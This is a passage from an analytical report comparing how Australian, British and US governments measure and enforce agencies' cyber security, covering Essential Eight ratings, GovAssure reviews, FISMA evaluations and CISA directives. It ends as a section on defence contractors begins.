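The results also depend on who assigns the rating. Agencies supply the answers in both systems, but they choose their own rating for Home Affairs, while ASD asks technical questions and works out the maturity level itself. An agency may sincerely believe it has MFA in place, then have to tell ASD that some of its users log in without it.

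Both headline figures can therefore be accurate summaries of what agencies reported, but ASD's is far more informative about whether agencies have the required cyber protections. The 92 per cent figure also doesn't show whether agencies have improved, because Home Affairs used a different scale until 2023–24.

### The Department of Parliamentary Services

The Department of Parliamentary Services (DPS) runs the computer network of Australia's Parliament, which has about 4,800 users and 11,000 devices. A state-sponsored attacker targeted the network in 2019. In 2024–25 DPS reported Level 2 on all eight measures, but it claimed full implementation only for restricting Office macros and marked the other seven as "risk managed".

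ANAO agreed with the rating for macros and rejected the other seven. For five measures, it found that the substitutes did not make up for what was missing. It rated the other two, MFA and backups, at Level 1. On backups, DPS could restore data in a test environment but had not recently tested whether it could recover its live systems after a disaster.

DPS relied mainly on two compensating controls. One, used to make up for late or unavailable patches, was a scanner that searches the network for known flaws and can install some patches. It worked properly on the systems it supported, but it did not support all of DPS's systems.

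The other control, a platform that collects activity logs and checks them for signs of an attack, was useful. When testers simulated attacks, DPS detected them and could respond. But ANAO had earlier found that some systems lacked adequate monitoring. Detection also happens only after an attacker has acted, so it can limit the harm from a missing safeguard but not fully replace that safeguard.

Some of the substitute controls did not yet exist. For several requirements, DPS wrote in its return that it planned to finalise and introduce a process for compensating controls. ANAO also found risks assigned to people who had left the department, and flaws that DPS was tolerating by default because no decision-maker had signed off the assessments. Home Affairs intends "risk managed" to be a temporary status, yet DPS had given similar reasons for its shortfalls every year since 2020–21. In 2024–25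 it cited a lack of resources for seven of the eight measures.

DPS's earlier returns were worse. When the head of DPS approved the 2022–23 return, they noted an imperative to reach Level 3 the following year, which was more than the rule required. The next return reported Level 3, although it described much the same problems as before and ANAO found no evidence that anyone had tested the controls. An internal working group later acknowledged that past ratings had relied on evidence such as "a verbal statement of intent". The acting chief information security officer ran tests in March 2025, and the next return reported Level 2.

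In-house testing made the department's self-assessment more accurate, but still not correct. The testers could check whether a setting was on or off, but DPS had to judge whether a substitute was good enough, and it decided in its own favour.

DPS is unusual because most of its users are not its own staff, and it has no agreement that obliges parliamentarians to follow the framework. All users share a network without proper internal divisions, so a weakness in one part can expose the rest. DPS accepted ANAO's recommendations and received money in the 2026–27 budget to improve its systems. Its case does not show how many of the 42 per cent of agencies that report managed risks have similar gaps. Home Affairs could not have told from the ratings alone either, and it had not asked DPS for more than the ratings.

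### The case for exceptions

There are good reasons to allow some exceptions. In its response to the 2017–18 audit, ASD argued that applying all of the Top Four is sometimes impracticable or "introduces additional risks", and that other controls may achieve a similar outcome. An agency with a limited budget might reduce risk more by isolating an old payments system than by perfecting the login page of an unimportant one. A uniform checklist can also encourage agencies to prioritise the wrong work. Agencies told the Attorney-General's Department that they often started with the easiest measures.

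In 2025, for example, DPS needed to replace an important business system that had reached the end of its life. The new system had serious unresolved security risks, including some under the Essential Eight, but waiting meant running the old one for longer. DPS switched to the new system in November under an interim approval, whereas a rule without exceptions would have kept the obsolete one in use.

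After failing the audit on administrator privileges, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet argued that agencies may choose controls according to risk, that its own controls were effective, and that the auditors had found no administrator with more access than the job required.

ANAO answered that the framework sets a minimum, and that the department could not show that one of the required controls was working. The department had a point about outcomes, since the audit found no excessive access and therefore little harm. But its yearly review did not reliably confirm that administrators still needed their privileges, so it might have missed a future administrator who no longer did. I think ANAO was right about the rule, though the department's failure was much milder than those at the National Archives.

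ANAO found that DPS had looked at the security risks of its new system too late. The original project plan had no milestone for a security assessment, and staff had reported important security work as complete when it was not. If DPS had looked at the risks earlier, it might not have had to choose between two insecure systems. Some exceptions are unavoidable only because of decisions the agency made months or years earlier.

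ANAO does not reject substitute controls outright. It tested those at DPS and failed them because they left systems uncovered. It also tested the alternative controls at Australia Post, a government-owned company that the mandate does not bind, and found them insufficient. Australia Post had decided that restricting programs on two systems was unsuitable for its operations, according to the trade publication FST. An exception is justified when testing has shown that the substitute covers the gap, but the organisations that wanted exceptions in these audits had not shown this.

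### Scanning from outside

ASD can check some protections over the internet, so it doesn't need to rely on what agencies report about them. These checks began with a contractor, Hivint, which scanned the government's public-facing systems between October 2017 and January 2018 and found widespread poor practice. Department heads then had to tell ASD how they were managing the risks, and most of the planned improvements were due within three to six months. ASD later built its own scanning programme, which sends agencies a quarterly report on their weaknesses.

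Email protection has improved since then. The scans look for a setting that tells other mail systems to reject or quarantine messages that falsely claim to come from an agency's address. In 2018 only 5 per cent of government domains had it working effectively. By May 2025 the share was 85 per cent, according to the Australian Signals Directorate.

ASD's scans provide some of the best evidence in the Australian record that measurement can help. They were regular, did not depend on self-reporting and identified exactly what agencies needed to fix. But at least at first, agencies were also under pressure because department heads had to answer for the results. The same group of department heads did not demand similar explanations from agencies that rated themselves low on the Top Four. Without a comparable set of agencies that ASD did not scan, it is impossible to separate the effect of measurement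 from the effect of having to explain the results.

The 85 per cent figure also overstates how widely agencies improved, because a few large operators with many domains drove the latest increase. Only 52 per cent of government bodies had the protection on at least 90 per cent of their domains, barely up from 49 per cent two years earlier.

Website encryption is the clearest evidence that measuring agencies' security is not enough to improve it. ASD also scanned for encryption and sent the results to the same agencies, yet the share of servers that passed was 35 per cent in May 2023 and 32 per cent in May 2025. Only 4 per cent of bodies had good encryption on at least 90 per cent of their servers. A site fails the test if it permits even one weak form of encryption, so most of the failing sites may still have encrypted their traffic. ASD attributes the recent decline mostly to finding additional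 servers that were badly configured, not to existing ones getting worse. Even so, years of measurement had not produced an improvement close to the one in email.

The amount of work may explain part of the difference. An administrator can protect a whole domain's email by changing a central record, whereas good encryption requires configuring each server correctly, including forgotten ones. If so, measurement works best when the fix is easy and one team can apply it, which is not true of replacing a legacy system.

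Audits provide some further evidence that being checked changes behaviour. The Future Fund corrected a faulty setting during ANAO's visit, and DPS carried out a new risk assessment during its own audit. ANAO says agencies often start making improvements in anticipation of an audit, though it has an interest in saying so. The Treasury would probably have finished its server project anyway, but the timing of the smaller changes at the Future Fund and DPS is hard to explain as coincidence.

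External scans also cannot check most of the Essential Eight. ASD built a tool that agencies can run on their own machines, but when ANAO described it in 2020–21, the tool did not cover administrator privileges, MFA or backups, because ASD considered that examining a single system was not enough to assess them. DPS later received its lowest marks on two of these measures, MFA and backups.

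## The United Kingdom's GovAssure: independent checks and a missed 2025 target

In April 2023 the British government launched GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check how well departments protect their most important computer systems. Australia's auditors had been recommending this remedy since 2018.

Until then Britain had also relied on self-assessment. In 2018 the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team that set security standards for the civil service, introduced minimum measures and asked departments to rate themselves against them every year, but nobody checked the answers. The group used those answers to estimate that 25 per cent of government organisations met the minimum in 2022, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

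### The 2025 and 2030 targets

In January 2022 the government published its first strategy for its own cyber security. It aimed to have its critical functions "significantly hardened to cyber attack by 2025", and every public sector organisation, including local councils, resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030.

"Significantly hardened" was a vague target. The government did not start agreeing with departments what their systems had to achieve until April 2023, 15 months after publishing the strategy. The first round of reviews ended in July 2024, which left departments at most 17 months to fund and finish the repairs.

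### How a review works

GovAssure has five stages:

1. The department describes its work, the threats it faces and the essential services it provides.
2. It identifies the critical IT systems behind those services and chooses which ones to assess. The Government Security Group agrees with it whether each system must meet a "baseline" or an "enhanced" profile. A profile is a set of outcomes from the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, wrote. The choice depends partly on how likely attackers are to target the department and how much risk it will accept.
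3. The department rates each system against the profile and gathers evidence.
4. An independent assessor reviews the ratings and the evidence.
5. The assessor writes a final report with recommendations, and the group agrees a "targeted improvement plan" with the department.

An outside assessor reviews systems only at the fourth stage, after the department has chosen which ones to submit. In the first round, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and most chose between one and three. The group required an independent review only for systems that belonged to lead departments (those responsible for other public bodies) or supported critical national infrastructure. Assessors therefore reviewed 58 of the 72, and the other 14 ratings remained self-assessments. Nobody has counted the government's critical systems, but the group believes the 72 are a small proportion of them.

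The group also launched the round three months late, before it had acted on all the lessons of the pilot, and was still writing guidance while departments filled in their assessments. Departments then took four months longer than planned, which the group attributed to staff shortages and to cyber incidents in the departments.

### What the assessors found

Most departments had overestimated their own resilience, and the weakest tended to overestimate it most. Assessors found low maturity in several basic controls, including monitoring systems for signs of attack, planning how to respond to one, and asset management, which means knowing what equipment and software the organisation has. A department that has lost track of a server is unlikely to patch it. The results were "substantially lower" than the Cabinet Office had expected, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated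 threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. In April 2024 the Government Security Group told ministers that the cyber risk to government was extremely high.

The National Audit Office concluded in January 2025 that the government would miss its 2025 target. It did not report how many systems met their profiles, so there is no British equivalent of Australia's 22 per cent. Departments chose the 58 systems from those they considered most important, which should have received the most attention, so the rest of the government's technology may well be in worse condition.

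### The systems GovAssure left out

GovAssure's definition of a critical system excludes legacy systems, even when an essential service depends on one. The Government Security Group left them out because many of the controls it recommends would not apply to them. This is partly reasonable, since a department learns nothing new when an assessor marks down a system for lacking updates that its maker stopped issuing years ago.

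But assessors could still have asked, for example, whether the department had isolated these systems from the rest of its network or searched them for known flaws. The government had no detailed answer to either question. Leaving legacy systems out also makes the government look more secure in GovAssure's results than it is. An unsupported operating system counts against an Australian agency's Essential Eight rating, whereas a British department could do well in GovAssure while running the same system outside the assessment.

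A separate survey gives some idea of what GovAssure missed. By March 2024, 27 departments had reported at least 228 legacy systems to the government's central digital office. The office rated 63 of them (28 per cent) "red", meaning that problems were both likely and serious. The survey relied on departments' own risk assessments, which lacked detail and covered other matters besides cyber security. GovAssure was supposed to replace this kind of self-assessment, but the government was still using it for the systems most likely to be vulnerable.

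When criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, its outdated network design let them reach more systems than a modern one would have. The library then had to modify or rebuild old software that would not run on secure modern servers. It had spent £600,000 on the recovery by March 2024. A year later it estimated the cost at £6 million to £7 million, over 40 per cent of its reserves, as the government's cyber director, Bella Powell, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

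### Why departments did not close the gaps

The assessors' work ends with a report, and departments must then fix the problems it identifies, for example by hiring someone to monitor a system for attacks. By August 2024 the Government Security Group had agreed improvement plans with departments, but by November it had not asked them for progress updates. Departments could not confirm funding for the plans until the Treasury set their budgets in the 2025 Spending Review.

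Central government struggled to hire cyber security staff. In 2023–24, a third of its cyber security posts were empty or held by temporary workers, according to the National Audit Office. In several departments, more than half the roles in the cyber team were vacant, and basic checking work suffered as a result. Of the security architects in post, who design systems' defences, 70 per cent were temporary.

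Digital leaders in government blamed low pay, slow civil service recruitment and competition from other employers. Yet temporary staff cost at least twice as much as permanent ones, so a department that cannot offer a competitive salary may end up paying more for a contractor. Recruitment freezes and headcount caps also stopped some departments from taking people from the government's own cyber training programmes.

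The Government Security Group forecast 751 cyber vacancies across government by 2030. It thought its 19 recruitment and training schemes could fill 399 of them if fully funded, leaving 352 unfilled. In January 2025 the schemes had only partial funding. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that the whole economy was short of cyber skills and that a new pay framework for digital staff was starting to help. The group's own cyber team cut its vacancy rate from 32 per cent in November 2022 to about 12 per cent in May 2024, which gives some support to her optimism.

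Money was the other constraint. In 2021 the government announced £1.6 billion for departments to spend on cyber security and legacy systems, but a review in January 2023 found that they had been allocated £1.3 billion. Inflation reduced what that would buy. In March 2024, departments had no fully funded plan to fix or replace 120 of the 228 legacy systems (53 per cent). They had at least put the worst first:

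| Risk rating | Legacy systems | Without a fully funded plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 63 | 14 | 22% |
| Not red | 165 | 106 | 64% |
| **All** | **228** | **120** | **53%** |

This is a reasonable way to ration money, though a lower-rated system can still let an attacker in.

It is less clear whether departments lacked the money or chose to spend it elsewhere. *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, said departments were unable rather than unwilling to act, because of their budgets, their systems and other risks they had to manage. However, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, concluded that departments had not done enough to prioritise cyber security.

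The spending record mostly supports the committee's side of this argument. In April 2024 the Government Security Group told ministers that some departments had significantly cut back their cyber improvement programmes to fund other priorities. Departments chose those cuts, even if tight budgets forced them to cut something. The choices may also have seemed sensible, because a shortfall in a public service causes complaints this year, while an unrepaired system may run for another five years without trouble.

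Few people were in a position to object. The head of each department is its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending and is responsible for its security. But many departments' top boards had no digital leader or cyber expert. Some departments did not know which parts of the work were the responsibility of the Government Security Group and which were the National Cyber Security Centre's. The group mostly offered guidance, not orders, and had no plan setting out what each department had to do by when. In April 2024 it asked departments to start writing their own plans, but it did not ask for regular reports on them.

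### Parliament's follow-up

The Public Accounts Committee published its own report in May 2025. According to *Government defences outpaced by hostile states and criminals* (Horton, 2025), 28 organisations had identified 319 legacy systems by January of that year, about a quarter of them rated red. The red share had fallen slightly since March 2024, but the number of red systems had risen from 63 to about 80. Only one more organisation had reported than in the earlier survey, so departments had probably found systems they had missed before, although some products may have lost their makers' support since then.

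The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, welcomed independent verification but said it had only confirmed how weak the government's defences were, as quoted in Professional Security's *UK government cyber battlements are crumbling*.

The government accepted all of the committee's recommendations, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes July 2025* (2025). By then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had taken over this work from the Cabinet Office. The government also promised to set out by spring 2026 what proportion of its critical and legacy systems it had assessed, and how it would stop departments from diverting money meant for their repair. These were the right promises because they addressed GovAssure's two largest gaps, which were its incomplete coverage of systems and its lack of money for repairs.

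### The 2026 action plan

In January 2026 the government gave up the 2030 date, conceding in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) that the target was "not achievable" by then. The plan's first phase runs to April 2027, its second to April 2029, and its third indefinitely. These dates are for setting up and expanding a new way of managing cyber security, and the timetable has no new deadline for making the whole public sector resilient.

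The government put over £210 million into the plan and created a Government Cyber Unit in DSIT to lead it. Knowlton-Hung counts roughly 465 central government bodies, so an even split would give each about £450,000, a fraction of what one attack cost the British Library. The comparison is a little unfair, because the money is for central work, and a service the unit builds once can protect hundreds of organisations. But departments still have to find the money to replace their own legacy systems.

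The plan addresses some of the reasons the first GovAssure reviews led to so little repair work. The unit will send technical experts into departments to help fix the weaknesses that assessors find, after a successful pilot in 2024–25. Accounting officers must appoint a board member with cyber expertise and a senior official to run security, and a new group of officials will hold them to account. The plan does not make clear what happens to an accounting officer who still falls short. A researcher named MacColl doubted that the measures and funding could make a difference, according to *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a notice from the London security think tank RUSI.

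Work on legacy systems soon fell behind schedule. In May 2026 DSIT postponed two related commitments from January to autumn: measuring what legacy systems cost, and tracking the money for repairs. It cited a lack of resources and its own reorganisation, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary on a website that covers parliamentary papers. Two days later, more than two years after the first survey, DSIT told the committee that it could not produce a list of legacy systems in order of priority. Its 2024 data were incomplete, and nobody had updated them to show which systems departments had since repaired or allowed to get worse, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) reports.

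Public bodies have made more progress on flaws that are easier to fix. DSIT runs a service that scans thousands of them from the internet and alerts whoever is responsible for each weakness. In September 2026, Knowlton-Hung said the median time to fix flaws in internet domains had fallen from about 50 days to eight, according to Poireault. He stressed that local teams made the fixes without being ordered to, because the service alerted them to what was wrong and fitted in with how they worked. He was promoting his own unit's approach, but the result resembles Australia's success with email protection.

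Knowlton-Hung also said that departments' assurance scores were improving every year, but too slowly to keep up with the threat. GovAssure may have contributed to the improvement, because its findings gave ministers a reason to pay for more central help. In January 2025, the National Audit Office could not yet judge GovAssure's lasting effect because the first round was too recent.

Replacing legacy systems is still the slow, expensive part, but AI may make it cheaper. In a pilot at the environment department, AI tools for repairing old code did nine months of work in four weeks, according to DSIT. Its staff then continued without DSIT's help, and four more organisations have joined the trials.

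## United States agencies: a broad security law and short binding directives

The United States has the outside checks that Australia's auditors kept asking for. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each federal agency's whole security programme every year. The same law lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of CISA, issue binding operational directives, each of which requires civilian agencies to carry out a specific task, usually by a set date.

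Agencies therefore work under a broad law and several narrow directives at once. Comparing them is useful because the organisations, their budgets and their old computers are largely the same under both.

### Annual ratings under FISMA

FISMA requires each agency to document and run a security programme for all the information and systems its work depends on. The programme must follow policies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and technical standards from NIST. The agency's chief information officer reports hundreds of figures to OMB. Separately, the inspector general gives the programme a maturity level from 1 to 5 in each of five areas: identifying systems and risks, protecting them, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. The inspector general then rates the whole programme as effective or not effective.

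Inspectors rate most large civilian agencies' security programmes not effective. *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, collects inspectors' ratings of 23 such agencies. Inspectors rated the programme not effective at 16 of them for fiscal 2020 (the year ending 30 September), 18 for 2021 and 15 for 2022. No more than eight agencies passed in any year from 2017 to 2022. The improvement in 2022 is uncertain because OMB told inspectors to assess only a core set of measures that year.

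Inspectors general reached mixed verdicts on individual agencies for fiscal 2025. The Small Business Administration had security policies but did not apply them consistently, according to SBA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*, a summary of its inspector general's findings. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs found long-standing weaknesses, though the department replied that the audit did not fully reflect its progress. The foreign aid agency USAID passed for the part of the year that its inspector general examined, according to USAID OIG's *USAID Implemented an Effective Information Security Program Through April 14, 2025*. USAID had also passed in 2021 and 2022, so an agency can pass repeatedly.

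Agencies' own figures look better. OMB converts them into a score out of 100, and its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) lists 12 agencies above 90, up from one the year before. But OMB changed how it selected the measures and collected the data in 2023, which may explain some of the increase.

### The dispute over the rating scale

Whether an agency passes depends partly on who inspects it, because inspectors may pass a programme that falls short of Level 4, OMB's usual standard. For 2021, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Education both scored Level 3 in all five areas. EPA's inspector rated the agency's programme effective, but Education's inspector failed the department's. A year later, EPA passed again with the same scores, while the departments of Energy, the Interior and the Treasury failed, although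 each scored at least as high as EPA in every area.

Inconsistent inspectors could in principle be responsible for the poor record. One way to check is to apply a single rule to the area scores that GAO published for all 23 agencies:

| Rule for passing | Agencies failing, 2021 | Agencies failing, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector's own verdict | 18 | 15 |
| Level 3 or higher in all five areas | 12 | 13 |
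| Level 4 or higher in at least three areas | 19 | 16 |
| Level 4 or higher in all five areas | 21 | 22 |

More than half the agencies fail in both years under even the most lenient of these rules. The trend is less certain, since three more agencies passed in 2022 by the inspectors' verdicts, while the number of failures rose by one under two of the three uniform rules.

In March 2022 GAO recommended that OMB replace the two-way verdict with a more precise scale, while keeping the five maturity levels. OMB refused, and its director wrote in December 2023 that the existing scale was precise enough and left room for context. In its 2024 report GAO also asked for measures that have clear targets, take account of risk, staffing and agency size, and track the causes of failure inspectors had identified. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed, but it objected that separate measures for large and small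 agencies would make agencies harder to compare. That is a fair argument against adjusting for size, but it doesn't justify a scale on which identical scores can receive opposite verdicts.

Figures that agencies report themselves can also mislead. One agency gave GAO the example of an organisation with ten systems. Nine are single servers that encrypt their stored data. The tenth has 100,000 devices and encrypts nothing. The organisation can report that 90 per cent of its systems use encryption, although fewer than 1 per cent of its devices do.

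GAO also asked the inspectors at these agencies and the Department of Defense why programmes were ineffective. Of the 24 inspectors, 21 cited weak management accountability, but only seven called it a significant factor. Nineteen cited a lack of resources, and only four called that significant. Most inspectors therefore saw these problems as only part of the explanation. When ASD asked Australian agencies about their own shortcomings, they mainly blamed old technology and money. Inspectors seem more willing to blame management, perhaps because they are assessing other people's work.

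The agencies with high ratings may also have had an easier job. Officials at the National Science Foundation credited committed leaders but also said their agency was smaller and simpler than others. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, said having few component organisations helped it install new tools. Good management and a small, centralised organisation often went together in GAO's examples, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

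### Open recommendations and zero trust plans

As of December 2022, federal agencies had yet to implement 190 (57 per cent) of GAO's 335 public recommendations on cyber security strategy and oversight.

There is no directly comparable figure for 2026. GAO's *Information Security*, a web page of open recommendations, listed 47 at the start of December, all from four reports published since the end of September. Forty-five of them were less than two weeks old, and every recommendation is open when GAO first makes it, so older ones are a fairer test. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (June 2025) made four recommendations about a programme through which CISA supplies agencies with security tools. DHS agreed with all four, but they were all still open in May 2026.

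Forty of the 47 recommendations on GAO's page concern zero trust architecture, an approach in which systems check every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. OMB had ordered agencies to reach specific zero trust goals by the end of September 2024. Almost two years later, nearly all of the 22 agencies in GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, published in November 2026, had fully developed plans, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance that GAO checked.

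GAO mainly checked plans and records, so the five agencies in FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) have not necessarily finished the work. One check, for example, found that 13 agencies had fully documented zero-trust progress on their most important systems, six had partly done so and three had not. Veterans Affairs was among the five, although its inspector general had found long-standing security weaknesses there for fiscal 2025.

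The reasons agencies gave GAO included a lack of staff and money. These shortages are a better excuse for unfinished installation than for an incomplete plan, but planning is harder in some agencies than in others. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, said it was tracking progress across its many component agencies instead of writing one central plan.

Agencies have made even less progress preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. None of the 24 agencies GAO audited had fully addressed the practices it selected, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

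### The 2017 directive on email and websites

In October 2017 DHS ordered civilian agencies to protect their email and websites, in three stages:

- **Within 90 days**, agencies had to offer encryption on their mail servers and start protecting their domains against forged email.
- **Within 120 days**, they had to switch off outdated forms of encryption and make their public websites use secure connections.
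- **Within a year**, they had to tell other mail systems to reject forged messages outright.

DHS scanned agencies' domains from the internet and sent them weekly reports.

By May 2019 agencies had completed between 83 and 99 per cent of the work on each requirement, according to GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020). But only six of 83 agencies (7 per cent) had met every requirement on every domain. Six had also done so in October 2018, when the last deadline passed, but three of those had since fallen out of compliance and three others had caught up. In March 2018, after the 120-day deadline, only three agencies had met all the requirements then due. These figures begin five months after the order, so they do not show how much protection agencies had before it.

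By the all-or-nothing measure, the narrow directive had a lower pass rate than the broad law, under which eight of 23 agencies passed in 2022. This is partly because agencies with more web hosts have more chances to fail. One agency in GAO's sample had ten hosts, and another had 2,848. If each host independently had a 99 per cent chance of passing, the smaller agency would have a 90 per cent chance of a perfect result and the larger one almost none. Agencies also keep adding websites, and one badly configured site can make an agency fail. The 83 to 99 per cent range better reflects how much agencies did, although a criminal needs only one unprotected domain to forge an official email.

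Some of the shortfall was outside agencies' control because more than 50 of them relied on email suppliers that did not let customers switch off one outdated encryption method. DHS raised this with the suppliers and granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. Officials at the General Services Administration told GAO that DHS had not consulted them about suppliers before issuing the directive. If it had, it might have found the problem before setting a deadline that many agencies could not meet.

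### Results of four other directives

GAO examined four more directives from the same period. Two were about flaws and devices, one about software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and one about the government's most important systems, which it calls high-value assets.

| Directive | Task and deadline | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws, 2015 | Fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 30 days | 58% on time in the first year, 87% in the second | DHS scans |
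| Network devices, 2016 | Secure firewalls and similar devices within 45 days | About half done in six months, all in two years | Agencies' reports |
| Kaspersky, 2017 | Find the software within 30 days and start removing it within 90 | All done by April 2018 | Agencies' reports |
| High-value assets, 2018 | Fix major weaknesses within 30 days | 18% on time, 62% by October 2019 | Agencies' reports |

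Agencies missed deadlines under every directive GAO examined except the one on Kaspersky. For example, they had until November 2016 to secure their network devices but did not report finishing until October 2018, partly because many devices were too old to fix and had to be replaced.

Progress could also reverse. In the fourth year of the directive on critical flaws, the share fixed on time fell from 85 to 61 per cent. DHS blamed a 35-day government shutdown, during which agencies sent home many of the people who fix flaws. The shutdown can explain much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. If flaws appeared evenly through the year, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, the on-time share would have fallen only to about 70 per cent. The shutdown may have left a backlog that caused the rest of the fall, or agencies may have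 been slowing down for other reasons.

In April 2019, DHS replaced this directive with a stricter one that gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and added a 30-day limit for the next most serious category.

### The 2021 directive on known exploited flaws

Most software flaws never become a serious problem, so agencies can waste time fixing the wrong ones. In November 2021, CISA published a catalogue of almost 300 flaws that attackers were known to have used. Its accompanying directive, *BOD 22-01*, ordered civilian agencies to fix each one by a set deadline. Agencies also had to update their procedures for handling flaws by 3 January 2022, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note, *CISA Releases Catalog of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Along With a Plan for Remediation* (2021). CISA kept adding flaws to the catalogue, so agencies had to keep fixing new ones under the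 same directive.

Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

There is much less public evidence of compliance with the 2021 directive than with the 2017 one. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA closed ten older emergency directives in January 2026, explaining that agencies had completed the work or that the 2021 directive now covered it. This suggests that CISA was satisfied with the earlier repairs, but it does not provide a compliance rate for the catalogue. There are also no comparable figures from before the directive, so it is impossible to say how much faster agencies became.

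CISA's view of agencies' progress was also incomplete. CISA relied partly on the monitoring programme that GAO reviewed in 2025. Officials at 22 of 23 agencies told GAO the programme had helped them reduce their exposure to known flaws and insecure settings, but seven agencies said poor data forced them to correct some security reports by hand. Many agencies had also blocked the internet addresses from which CISA runs its scans, according to a guide by the consultancy IANS Research, *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). An agency may have good reasons to block unknown scanners, but blocking CISA's undermines CISA's ability to check the agency's security from outside.

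CISA replaced the directive on 10 June 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the new directive also revokes the 2019 directive on internet-facing systems. It does not revoke the 2017 directive on email and websites. Four factors now determine how urgently an agency must act on a flaw: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies may leave some low-risk flaws until a system's next major upgrade.

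Other parts of the new directive are stricter. CISA (2026) tells agencies to keep their systems open to its scans and confirm their internet-facing addresses every quarter. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they fixed the flaw, because a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA also warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on systems that lack it.

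The new priorities make sense, but they will complicate comparisons with the earlier record. An agency that leaves a minor flaw unfixed may now be following the rules, even though the same decision could have breached the old directive.

### Why some directives worked better than others

The difficulty of the task seems to explain most of the differences. The directives on critical flaws and high-value assets both set a 30-day deadline, and in both cases DHS told agencies what was wrong. Agencies fixed between 58 and 87 per cent of critical flaws on time in the first three years, but only 18 per cent of the major weaknesses in high-value assets. A critical flaw often needs only a software update, while a weakness in a high-value asset may require an agency to redesign its network, which one agency expected to take more than a year.

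A narrow rule can therefore still be hard to follow. The high-value assets directive applied to a limited set of systems, but some of the repairs were as hard as anything in a broad security programme. By contrast, 10 of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample had no Kaspersky software to remove.

Outside checks also help, though the evidence for this is weaker. DHS could scan for compliance with the directives on critical flaws and on email and websites, and agencies did fairly well on both. But agencies also reported removing all their Kaspersky software, even though the scans could not detect it. In Australia, scans preceded a large improvement in email protection but none in website encryption.

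Results are more trustworthy when DHS can observe them directly. DHS reported that every agency had secured its network devices by October 2018, yet two of the 12 agencies in the sample could not show GAO that they had finished. DHS had not verified agencies' claims because its scans could not reach inside their networks and it lacked the staff to check by hand. GAO recommended that DHS check a selection of claims, concentrating on the greatest risks, and DHS agreed.

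Deadlines probably helped too, even though agencies often missed them. Before 2015, agencies had no deadline for fixing critical flaws. The median time to fix one was 16 days in the directive's first year and six days in its second. DHS attributed this partly to its clear deadlines. But a deadline cannot make up for a lack of other support. Agencies also had a deadline for zero trust, and 17 of 22 still had gaps in their plans or records almost two years after it passed. GAO still recommended in September 2026 that OMB give agencies a clear timeline for securing devices connected to their networks.

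The best evidence for central help comes from a different project, in which CISA bought 54 agencies software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. By September 2023, according to OMB, 76 agencies had software of this kind on at least 80 per cent of their known machines. CISA had helped 36 of them. The other 40 did not need its help, but for the agencies that received it, having CISA buy and install the software removed two common obstacles, a lack of money and a lack of staff.

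CISA's help did not always lead to full implementation. Officials at 21 of 23 agencies told GAO in 2025 that they had not fully implemented the network security and data protection parts of the monitoring programme, and several blamed a lack of guidance. The central agency can also run short of staff. DHS was supposed to carry out 142 assessments of high-value assets in fiscal 2019 but completed 73.

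These explanations overlap, and five directives are too few to separate them properly. DHS also chose which problems to address by directive, and may have favoured those that agencies could fix quickly. If so, rewriting a broad security law as a series of short orders would not produce the same success rate, because those orders would also have to cover the harder problems.

Agencies made much of this progress without facing penalties. Weak consequences may matter less when a task is simple, the deadline is clear and someone else can see whether the work is finished. The directives don't show whether penalties would get agencies to do the harder work. Defence contractors are a better test of that, because they can lose money if they make false claims about their security.

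## Defence contractors: what changed when companies' claims were checked

Unlike government agencies, American defence contractors choose to bid for their work and profit from it. If the implementation gap came mainly from civil service pay, government budgeting or a lack of penalties, contractors should have a much smaller gap.

Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon's contracts have required companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified data to meet a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171. At first the Pentagon mostly took the companies' word that they complied.

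### How the Pentagon scores a company

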